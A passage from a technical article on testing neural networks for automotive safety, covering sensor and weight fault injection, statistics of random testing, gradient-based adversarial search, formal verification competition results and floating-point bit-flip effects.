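The scaled 64-bit reading exists only inside the computer, so a stuck bit there is a poor imitation of a broken sensor. A sensor circuit typically outputs a whole number, for example 0 to 4,095 for 0 to 5 volts. If the second-highest of its 12 bits is stuck at 1, a cell at 3.0 volts reads as 4.25 volts, while every reading between 3.75 and 5 volts remains correct. The error and the range it affects both differ from those in the RISE campaign. To imitate this fault, the tester has to inject it before the scaling.

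The injection point also determines which checks can detect the fault. A check on the raw sensor reading cannot detect a fault that arises later, when the computer stores the scaled copy. If the tester injects every fault into the scaled copy, the campaign provides no evidence about the check on the raw reading. Yet sensor faults are also hazardous. *A Sensor-Fault-Estimation Method for Lithium-Ion Batteries in Electric Vehicles* lists overcharging and over-discharging as possible results of a faulty voltage sensor.

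The injected fault is unusually broad for a memory fault. A single broken memory cell would normally corrupt only the reading stored there, perhaps one of the 300 voltages used for an estimate. Skoglund and colleagues corrupted the same bit in all 300, which fits a fault in a register or data line that every voltage reading passes through.

### How far the battery results apply

The campaign covers one network, one data set and one temperature. The cell was new, although Skoglund told Min that part of a network's potential advantage is that it can capture how batteries age. The data contain only discharge cycles, but overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results also illustrate what would happen in cycles with charging, but they did not test any. They also did not inject offsets, oscillations or completely frozen signals.

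Some of these gaps would take little computation to close. Wong and colleagues' test set contains four driving cycles at each of three temperatures, so running all 372 faults on all of them would take 4,464 runs of a small network. Testing an aged battery would need new measurements. Skoglund and colleagues propose a simple monitor that can block dangerous estimates but leave testing it to future work.

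They did not run a conventional estimator with the same faults either. If a fault doubled every current reading, software that adds up current would also count a discharge of 1 ampere-hour from this 3 ampere-hour cell as 2, and its estimate would end up 33 percentage points too low. The campaign therefore does not show that replacing conventional software with a network makes the charge estimate more sensitive to stuck bits.

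## Looking for the worst case: random sampling, guided search and proof

Skoglund and colleagues could inject every stuck-bit fault on their list because there were only 372. There are too many possible small numerical errors to list. The battery estimator reads 900 values for each estimate, so even if each value could have only ten different errors, there would be 10⁹⁰⁰ combinations. A tester who has set a limit on the disturbance therefore needs another way to find out whether any disturbance within that limit breaks the requirement.

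| Method | If it finds a violation | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The violation is real | Violations are probably rare among inputs drawn the same way |
| Guided search | The violation is real | The search may have missed one |
| Proof | The violation is real if a run of the network confirms it | Either a guarantee for the whole region or no answer |

### How much a clean run of random tests is worth

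The two-unit network from the earlier sections outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.50 and 1 from 0.51 onwards, with a steep rise in between. Suppose a tester measures the slope at randomly chosen inputs between 0 and 1. Each test has a 1 per cent chance of landing on the steep part. The probability that every test misses it is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) for 100 independent tests and 5 per cent for 300.

A tester normally does not know the share p of inputs that fail and wants to limit it from the results. If n independent tests all pass, the usual limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had a 5 per cent chance:

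(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of inputs fail. To show that fewer than one image in a million fails, the tester needs three million tests without a failure. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The formula assumes independent tests, but video frames are not independent. A minute of driving at 30 images a second gives 1,800 images, but if they all show the same car in the same light, they may provide little more evidence than one test. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and only to the average failure rate across those inputs. If a tester spreads 300 clean tests evenly over ten regions of the input domain, each region has 30, and the limit for a single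 region is about 10 per cent. A tester who retrains the network on its failures needs fresh inputs for the next test, because the new network has already learned from the old ones.

A better test at each input can save many runs. If the tester compares each input with its neighbours 0.01 away on either side and allows a change of 0.05, as in the earlier requirement, 2.9 per cent of inputs fail instead of 1 per cent. The chance that a hundred tests all miss the problem is then only 5 per cent.

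### Why noise rarely finds the nearest failure

Random sampling is much worse at finding the smallest harmful change to an image. An image of 200 by 200 pixels in three colours has 120,000 values. If noise changes each value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, the whole disturbance has an L2 length of about 0.05 × √120,000, or 17. If the boundary between "pedestrian" and "empty road" is flat near this image and only 0.2 away, the noise almost never crosses it, even though the disturbance is 87 times as long as that distance.

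Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is 0.05 however many pixels the image has. The noise crosses the boundary only if this part exceeds 0.2, or four standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.00003. A tester who tries 10,000 noisy copies has a 73 per cent chance of seeing no failure. But a car that kept seeing this scene at 30 images a second would misread it about once every 18 minutes. With noise of 0.02 per value, the boundary is ten standard deviations away, and random noise would almost certainly not cross it in any practical test campaign.

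Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a general version of this in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If the boundary is flat, a disturbance in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest effective one to change the answer, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 350 for the image above). The result also holds approximately for boundaries that curve only slightly, and the deep image classifiers they tested matched it closely. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports similar agreement for both kinds of noise.

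Fawzi and colleagues also studied disturbances that are only partly random. If a search can use any combination of m randomly chosen directions, the factor falls to √(d/m). When m is 1 per cent of d, the shortest harmful disturbance is only about ten times as long as the worst case. A disturbance can therefore do damage without being finely tuned in every pixel.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry in reverse, to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the share μ of noisy copies that a network gets wrong:

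distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise per value, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 0.23. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, noise of this strength has a length of about 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors that a gradient search could find, on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the prediction.

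The formula also implies that a noise test with no failures rules out little. If none of 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.05 fails, μ is probably below 0.0003, so a flat boundary is probably no closer than about 0.17. Ruling out one closer than 0.25 would take about ten million copies without a failure.

Real boundaries are not always this simple. A network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle, and from that rate the formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that error found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the estimate. But a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

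### Following the slopes of the network

A guided search uses the gradient, the list of slopes of one output with respect to every input. The method that computes slopes for training can also compute these, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. The tester changes the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, which is the reverse of training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It changes every input by the full permitted amount δ, in whichever direction raises the output F:

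x′ = x + δ × sign(∇F(x))

For the node with 10,000 inputs in the first section, this single step finds the worst-case shift, which random changes practically never produce.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, because the gradient changes as the inputs change. If a step moves an input further than δ from its original value, the program sets it back to the limit. Testers usually repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the worst result. For the distance requirement from the earlier section, F is the estimated distance, and the network fails if any permitted image raises it by more than 0.75 metres. For a classifier, F can be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one.

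The tester has to check that a camera could produce the altered image. If all 120,000 values in the example affect the output equally, changing each by 0.0006 is enough to reach the boundary at 0.2. An ordinary 8-bit image has steps of 0.0039, so rounding would remove the whole disturbance when the image is saved. An 8-bit image can still cause the failure, but about 17,700 of the values must change by one step each, all in the direction that moves the output toward the boundary.

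A search that finds nothing does not prove that the network is stable. For example, suppose the starting input to the two-unit network is 0.48 and δ is 0.03. The input 0.51 is within the limit and raises the output from 0 to 1. But the slope at 0.48 is 0, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, and so does PGD if it starts there. If PGD starts at random inputs between 0.45 and 0.51, each start has a one-in-six chance of landing on the steep part, and the chance that ten starts all miss it is 16 per cent.

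*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens in larger networks. The annual competition is for verifiers, programs that try to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with PGD. On classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the best tools. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from gradient search, it found none, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. PGD is therefore a good first test for ordinary image networks, but a PGD search that finds no counterexample is a bad basis for claiming that no failure exists.

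Some practical designs also have slopes of zero almost everywhere. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers that save computing power by reducing intermediate values to +1 or −1, an operation that is flat except at the jump between the two values. On 45 test cases, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, the second-placed tool found 22 and the third-placed tool found one. The zero slopes probably explain part of the difference between the tools.

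A car maker may not have the gradient if its supplier keeps the weights secret. SobolBox, another entrant, only needs to run the network. It spreads trial inputs evenly over the permitted region and searches around those with the most extreme outputs. If the outputs it finds stay within the limit, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 cases with generated images of a car ahead, it got two wrong. It probably reported both as safe, since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 12 of the cases and SobolBox in only ten.

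### When the worst case matters without an attacker

An engineer might reasonably doubt that a worst-case search belongs in a safety case, because sensor noise is not selected to be the worst disturbance, as an attacker's input would be. If a brake responds only after three consecutive images, noise that is independent from one image to the next would have to cross the boundary in the example three times in a row, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

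Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide some support for this doubt. They trained networks on an artificial visual task in which they controlled which images could occur. An unrestricted search found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. When they allowed only images that the task could produce, the number of such errors fell by 90 per cent. The rest lay near the true boundary between the classes, as did the ordinary test errors, and people also find images there harder. The task was far simpler than a street scene, so the 90 per cent reduction may not hold for driving.

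A safety engineer needs to find the errors that remain, and can do so by searching over physical quantities instead of single pixels. Four numbers can describe a drop on the lens: two for its position, one for its size and one for its opacity. Suppose one in every 100,000 combinations makes the network miss a pedestrian whom a person could still see. A test with 10,000 random drops would have a 90 per cent chance of missing this failure. But if 100,000 cars each met such a scene with a new drop once a day, about one of them would fail every day. A drop can also stay in place for seconds, so waiting for three consecutive images would not help. A guided search over the four numbers has a better chance than random sampling of finding the failure before it happens on the road.

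An unrestricted search can also help engineers roughly estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by sampling. If the search finds a failure at a distance of 0.2, the formula from Ford and colleagues gives an estimated failure rate of 3 in 100,000 under noise of 0.05. Engineers should record what physical event could cause each counterexample and how long that event would last. A counterexample made of thousands of tiny pixel changes with no physical cause is a reason to examine the safety margin more closely, but it is weak evidence that the car will miss a pedestrian.

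### Proof by intervals, lines and cases

A proof has to cover every input in a region at once. The simplest method, interval propagation, passes whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The table shows this method applied to the two-unit network, y = h₁ − h₂, where the output must vary by at most 0.1 within each range.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Computed output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
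| 0.48 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Proven |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Violated |
| 0.60 to 0.61 | 10 to 11 | 9 to 10 | 0 to 2 | Inconclusive |

In the second row, the tester confirms the violation by running the network at 0.50 and 0.51, which gives 0 and 1. The wide range alone does not prove a violation, because computed ranges can be too wide. In the third row, the true output is 1 throughout, but the method computes a range of 0 to 2. It subtracts the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁ to get 0, and the lowest h₂ from the highest h₁ to get 2. Neither pair can occur together, because both units rise with x, but the method ignores this connection when it combines their ranges.

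One remedy is to split the input range. If the tester divides 0.60 to 0.61 into 20 equal pieces, the computed output range for each piece is 0.95 to 1.05, which is just narrow enough. Splitting each of five inputs into 20 pieces would make 3.2 million boxes, and an image has far too many inputs for this to be practical.

A better remedy is to express each unit's value in terms of the input x. For x between 0.60 and 0.61, both units are on, so h₁ = 100x − 50 and h₂ = 100x − 51. The x terms cancel when y is computed, so y is exactly 1.

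This becomes harder when a unit may be either on or off. Between 0.50 and 0.52, the weighted sum z of the second unit runs from −1 to 1, and h₂ is 0 for half of the range and z for the other half. The verifier encloses this bent curve between two straight lines. Suppose it has to prove that the output never exceeds 1, for which it needs a lower line for h₂:

- With the line h₂ ≥ 0, the output is at most h₁, which can reach 2. The result is inconclusive.
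- With the line h₂ ≥ z, the output is at most (100x − 50) − (100x − 51) = 1, which proves the property.

Any slope between these two is also valid, and modern verifiers adjust the slopes to get the tightest result. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to this step.

In a deep network, even well-chosen lines leave gaps that add up over the layers. The verifier can then branch, treating "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases. In the example, h₂ is off for inputs up to 0.51, and the output in that range equals h₁, which is at most 1. Above 0.51 both units are on and the output is exactly 1. Each case contains only straight lines, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate. But 30 undecided units can produce more than a billion cases. Verifiers therefore branch only where the faster calculation fails, and stop when they have covered every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

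Branching makes a large difference in practice. On a small object detector in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, which uses lines without branching, proved 8 of 72 cases, while α,β-CROWN, which also branches, proved 66.

### What current verifiers can handle

The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of test cases. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on the tasks closest to driving.

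| Task | Cases | Proven | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Detecting objects in small images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Distance to a car ahead, in generated images | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The object detector is a reduced version of the well-known YOLOv2 and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The automotive images in Henriksson's experiments had up to about 700 times as many pixels. The property is also modest, requiring only that at least one of the detector's boxes still report the same object with enough confidence. Its description gives no limit on how far the box may move, so a proof would not necessarily ensure that a distance estimate stays within 0.75 metres.

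The distance task comes closer to the physical search described above. One network, the generator, produces a camera image from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The proof therefore covers only images that the generator can produce, which is an advantage only if they resemble those from a real camera.

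For physical disturbances, the provable range can be tiny. In MetaRoom, a set of indoor scenes for robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases in which the camera moves slightly. But its designers give as examples a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car's camera that is misaligned by half a degree is rotated 2,000 times as far as in that example.

Networks with few inputs are much easier to verify. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks, each with five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, some cases took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. A vehicle function with a handful of sensor inputs might allow a proof over much of its input domain, whereas a proof for a camera network usually covers small changes to one image. The 3/n rule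 then applies to the images. If a tester picks 300 at random and proves the property for each, the property probably fails for fewer than 1 per cent of such images.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for state-of-the-art networks of this kind on CIFAR-10. When each value could change by up to 2/255, or about 0.008, one network classified 83.5 per cent of undisturbed images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer stable and correct for 66.0 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for changes up to 8/255, or 0.031, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The limit of 0.02 in the distance requirement lies between these two sizes of change.

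The other limitation is computing time. Across six such networks and 60,000 cases, 2,994 cases were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. These unsuccessful attempts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

### Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The organisers counted 94 such errors for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They found none for Vibecheck, which came second, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

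Wrong proofs are hard to notice when the test cases contain few counterexamples. On a set of image-classifier test cases from which the designers had removed most of those with known counterexamples, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have been right, but a wrong proof would have been hard to detect on this set. An engineer who needs a proof for a safety case should confirm it with a second, independently written verifier.

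Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in the car. Verifiers generally prove properties of the network as a mathematical function with exact numbers, while the car's chip rounds every result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, while one using 64-bit numbers gets the correct answer. The order of additions also matters, and a chip that works on many sums in parallel may change the order from run to run. Szász and colleagues proved that output limits that are correct for the exact network can be wrong for the deployed one.

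The cruise control results seem to include such a case. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. There were only 50 cases, and 34 plus 17 is 51, so at least one case counted as both proven and refuted. Yet none of the three tools was penalized. The competition's rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because rounding alone could decide such a case.

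An engineer can reduce this problem by proving a stricter limit than the car needs, such as 0.70 metres instead of 0.75, and by running the cases closest to the limit on the car's own chip. The 5-centimetre margin is enough only if it exceeds the largest rounding difference, which a few test runs cannot establish. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, because a verifier can include a known bound on its rounding error in the proof.

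## Injecting faults inside the network: weights, activations and hardware

A particle strike can flip a bit in a chip's memory, or an ageing circuit can hold a bit at 0. The network then computes with a wrong number even if the camera image is perfect. These faults differ from rounding, which the chip does by design. Fault injection inside the network changes a weight, an intermediate value or the hardware, and leaves the input unchanged.

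Salay and Czarnecki judge ISO 26262's fault injection test applicable to learned components and suggest randomly altering the weights of a trained network. They do not specify how many weights to alter, by how much, or what result is acceptable. The acceptable result depends on whether the altered weight represents a hardware fault or a software error. In their view, a very low failure rate is acceptable in hardware because nobody can eliminate random hardware faults, whereas engineers can eliminate every software error that appears on a known input. A very low failure rate would therefore be acceptable if the altered weight represents a bit flipped by a particle, but any failure on a known input would be unacceptable if it represents damage to the weight file during conversion for the car's chip.

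### Where to inject the fault

*Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) compares four levels at which a tester can inject a fault.

| Level | What the tester changes | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Weights or intermediate values in the program | Low to medium | Low, and fast enough for large networks |
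| Hardware simulation | A model of the chip's registers and logic, often at "register-transfer level" | Medium to high | Low if the model is available, but very slow |
| Physical platform | Memory or registers of a real processor | Low to medium | Higher, but the equipment is reusable |
| Radiation | The chip itself, in a particle beam | Highest | Highest, and the chip is seldom reusable |

Testers who inject faults on a real processor still choose them from a fault model, so the faults are not necessarily more realistic. Hardware simulation is more realistic but can be slow. Ruospo and colleagues cite a network with only seven layers that took about 25 minutes to process a single input. At that speed, 35,000 runs would take 20 months on one simulator.

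Radiation produces real faults, but the tester cannot choose which bit to hit. Results may also differ between chips of the same type. Ruospo and colleagues cite a study of 26 reprogrammable chips in which results varied with the device and the temperature.

Low supply voltage is another physical cause of bit errors in memory. *NeuralFuse* (2023) deals with networks affected by these errors, and tests them with 1 per cent of the bits wrong. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) calculates the expected number of errors by multiplying the error rate by the bits per weight and the number of weights. For a million 8-bit weights, a 1 per cent error rate gives 80,000 wrong bits, so a test at this rate is a poor substitute for testing the effect of a particle strike that flips one bit.

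### A bit-flip campaign step by step

Suppose a network has a million 32-bit weights, and the fault model is one flipped bit at a time. There are 32 million possible faults, and testing each on 1,000 images would take 32 billion runs. Pairs of flips would give about 5 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so the tester has to draw a random sample.

The usual formula for the sample size is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

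where e is the margin of error, p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent and 2.58 for 99 per cent). Testers usually set p to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires 385 faults, and a margin of 1 point at 99 per cent requires about 16,600.

The formula does not include the total number of possible faults, which hardly matters if it is much larger than n. This partly answers Henriksson's objection that nobody can test enough combinations in a network with millions of parameters. A sample can estimate the average effect of a random flip, but it will probably miss the worst flip.

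The margin of error also has to be small compared with the failure rate. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) tested this on a network built into a reprogrammable chip with 1.9 million possible faults in its configuration memory. The study first injected about 194,000 faults, then repeated the campaign with wider margins. It concluded that the results were trustworthy with a margin of 1 percentage point, which took about 16,000 faults, but not with a margin of 5 points.

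The tester also decides how long each fault lasts. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) keeps each set of weight faults in place for 1,000 images, because a computer typically loads the weights once and reuses them. Faults in activations, the intermediate values that nodes pass on, change with every image. A braking system that needs three consecutive images before it acts may be unaffected by an activation fault that spoils one of them, but a weight fault can affect every image until the computer reloads the weights.

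To save time, that campaign mostly flipped only the nine bits that hold a number's sign and exponent. If flips in the other 23 bits cause no failures, its failure rate will be 3.6 times the rate for all 32 bits, so a report should state which bits the tester flipped.

The tester then sorts the outcomes as in the battery campaign, from faults that have no effect to silent failures and crashes. A flipped bit can also make the network return an invalid value, either infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result.

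An invalid number (NaN) can go undetected because asking whether it is larger or smaller than another number always returns "false". A program that brakes when the distance is below 15 metres will not brake if the distance is NaN, and a check that rejects distances above 200 metres will accept it. The tester should count a NaN as detected only if a check catches it.

Fault injection measures the probability of a failure once a fault has occurred. To estimate how often the car will fail, engineers also need the rate of faults. If a memory suffered 1,000 uncorrected bit flips in a billion hours and 1.5 per cent of them caused a wrong output, the network would produce 15 wrong outputs in that time. Error-correcting memory reduces the number of uncorrected flips. But it takes extra chip area and computation, and typically cannot correct several flipped bits at once, according to *Towards a Safety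 Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### Why one exponent bit dominates

A 32-bit floating-point number works like the battery estimator's 64-bit readings, but it has only eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its formula subtracts 127 rather than 1023 from the stored exponent. Its bits are usually numbered from 31, the sign, down to 0, the reverse of the numbering in the battery campaign. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 0.05, which is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵.

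| Flipped bit | Part of the number | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Sign | −0.05 |
| 30 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 29 | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 25 | Sixth exponent bit | 0.8 |
| 23 | Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| 22 | Highest fraction bit | 0.034 |
| 0 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.05, changed by about 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Bit 30 is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Flipping it adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies a weight of 0.05 by 2¹²⁸. The next few bits are already 1 in a weight of this size, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost nothing. This effectively removes one connection among thousands, which a network can often tolerate.

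As with the battery readings, the effect also depends on the stored value. Flipping bit 30 turns 1.5 into NaN, 3 into practically 0, and 0 into 2. Many activations are exactly 0 because the activation function often sets negative sums to 0, so the same flip can do much less harm to an activation than to a weight.

A network can have a low average failure rate and still contain many weak points. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) estimated that in 40 to 50 per cent of a model's parameters, flipping a single bit might cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent. If each of these parameters has only one such bit out of 32, 1.3 to 1.6 per cent of random flips would do this much damage. An attacker does not have to rely on random flips. Hong and colleagues also studied Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, and found that a single flip could cut accuracy by up to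 99 per cent.

Smaller number formats limit the damage a bit flip can do. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) models flips in 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and in the fixed-point format Q2.5, which usually has a sign bit, two whole-number bits and five fraction bits. The next table shows the most damaging flip for a weight near 0.05 in each of these formats and in an 8-bit integer format scaled to weights from −0.5 to 0.5.

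| Format | Stored weight | After the most damaging flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05 | About 3,280 |
| Q2.5 | 0.0625 | −3.94 |
| Scaled 8-bit integer | 0.051 | −0.45 |

In the last row, the damaged weight is no larger than weights the layer might already contain. Q2.5 does worse because its range is much wider than these weights need. However, the 8-bit formats have fewer harmless bits. In the scaled integer format, flipping either of the two highest bits changes the weight by a quarter or half of the whole range.

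An 8-bit network also usually contains some 32-bit numbers, such as the scale that converts a layer's integers back into weights. A flip in bit 30 of that scale corrupts every weight that depends on it. A campaign that injects faults only into the 8-bit weights would miss this.

### Sampling faults by the value they hit

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by using the link between a bit flip's effect and the stored value. For each layer and bit, it divides the stored values into ranges in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It injects more faults into ranges that are common and whose effect is hard to predict, then weights the results by how often each range occurs. A run counts as a failure if the network's top answer differs from the reference run.

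TreeFI was tested on ResNet8, a small image classifier, and DeiT-Tiny, a transformer network that splits an image into patches and computes how they relate. The target was a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence. The table compares TreeFI with an earlier sampling method.

| Faults | Injections, earlier method | Injections, TreeFI | Time, earlier method | Time, TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
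| ResNet8 activations | 740,354 | 34,934 | 7 h 13 min | 28 min |
| ResNet8 weights | 753,050 | 79,426 | 14 h 34 min | 1 h 30 min |
| DeiT-Tiny activations | 1,664,695 | 34,816 | Not completed | 6 h 42 min |
| DeiT-Tiny weights, six layers | 310,446 | 48,465 | 100 h 55 min | 15 h 46 min |

These numbers exceed 16,600 because the margin applies to each layer and bit separately, not just to the network average. Bit 30 was the most failure-prone.

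For ResNet8 activations, Bires and colleagues also ran all 9,437,184 injections. TreeFI identified the same bits and layers as most vulnerable, with average errors inside the 1-point target. But 28 of the 88 combinations of settings they tried missed the target for at least one layer and bit. They recommend moderate settings, all of which met the target on ResNet8.

No such check exists for the transformer, because a complete campaign was not feasible. The two sampling methods gave similar results where they could be compared, but both could be wrong in the same way. The campaigns also cover only single bit flips in 32-bit numbers. Bires and colleagues say they did not assess how realistic this fault model is. TreeFI reduces the work a campaign takes, but it does not make the injected faults more like those in a car.

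### Damaged weights in a driving network

In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, a master's thesis from Turin, Munir (2026) tested YOLOP, a network closer to those used in cars. It detects objects, marks the drivable area and finds lane lines in the same camera image. Munir added random noise to its weights in five patterns meant to imitate hardware damage. Two of these are "bullet wake", a diagonal trail through a table of weights, and "shattered glass", a dense cluster of adjacent rows and columns.

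Each pattern had 204,000 possible cases, from combining 102 weight tables, 100 noise strengths and 20 random seeds. Munir sampled 385 cases per pattern and ran each on five driving videos. A case counted as unusable if its output differed too much from the undisturbed output on any of several measures. One measure was overlap, the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together, which had to be at least 90 per cent.

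| Pattern | Reported as unusable | Lane-line overlap below 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Row | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Column | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Bullet wake | 9.9% | 14.1% |
| Shattered glass | 10.5% | 14.0% |

The last two rows cannot be right. Any case that fails the overlap measure is unusable, so the first percentage should never be lower than the second. In the city video, 73 bullet-wake cases failed on lane-line overlap, but only 42 were counted as unusable. The count of unusable cases seems to leave out this measure, so the true share for each pattern is at least 14 per cent, and it is unclear which is worse. The thesis's abstract also lists row faults among the most harmful, but they rank fourth of five in its results.

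Munir found lane lines the most vulnerable output and object detection the least. The overlap measure may explain part of this difference. If a lane line 10 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with the original falls to 82 per cent and the case counts as a failure. A drivable area 500 pixels wide that moves by the same amount still has an overlap of 99.6 per cent. Whether a one-pixel shift matters depends on what the car does with the line.

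The sample is large enough to estimate an overall failure rate but not to rank parts of the network. Each weight table received only three or four faults per pattern and video. In the city video, the table ranked most vulnerable to single-weight faults failed in all three cases. That would happen one time in 20 even if its true failure rate were 37 per cent.

The noise was also scaled to the normal spread of the weights, so it could not produce a jump anywhere near as large as the one to 10³⁷. The thesis's software can inject bit flips, but the main campaign did not use them. The campaign's results therefore apply to moderate numerical damage and do not show how often a flipped bit would disable YOLOP.

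### Mutation testing

Testers can also alter a network to find out how good their test set is. In mutation testing, they make many slightly faulty copies of the network, called mutants, and run the same tests on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests expose. In Kim and colleagues' trial with 101 faulty classifiers, the ordinary test images had a mutation score of 44 per cent.

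Fault injection and mutation testing may change the same weight, but a changed output counts against the network in fault injection and in favour of the test set in mutation testing, because it shows that the tests can detect the fault. Suppose an engineer disables a node that responds strongly to small pedestrians and no test fails. This looks like good fault tolerance in fault injection, but in mutation testing it may show that the test set contains no distant children.

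Good tests can still get a low score because some mutants behave exactly like the original on every realistic input, so no test could expose them. Flipping the lowest fraction bit often produces such a mutant. By contrast, Salay and Czarnecki point out that changing the network at random during training is a form of regularization, a way to keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

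### Does tolerance of weight faults show stability?

There is little reason to expect a network that tolerates damaged weights to also tolerate disturbed inputs, so one test campaign may not provide evidence for both. A node multiplies each input by a weight, so the effect of a weight error depends on the size of the input, while the effect of an input error depends on the size of the weight.

A network's sensitivity to input changes can differ greatly from its sensitivity to weight faults. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the first unit computes 100x − 50 when it is on. At x = 1, lowering the input by 0.01 leaves the network's output at 1, but a fault that raises the first unit's weight from 100 to 101 doubles the output to 2. The reverse happens in a single node that computes y = 100x near x = 0.001. The same weight fault changes its output by only 0.001, while an input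 change of 0.01 changes it by 1.

The most direct experiment suggests that training a network to withstand altered inputs can even make it less tolerant of faults in its weights. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some in the ordinary way and others on images altered by a worst-case search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The second group still classified about 91 per cent of images correctly under such changes. But as the researchers set more of the weights to zero, these networks lost accuracy sooner than the ordinary ones, with a clear gap once more than 20 per cent of the weights were zero. Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study that found the same trade-off in another type of network.

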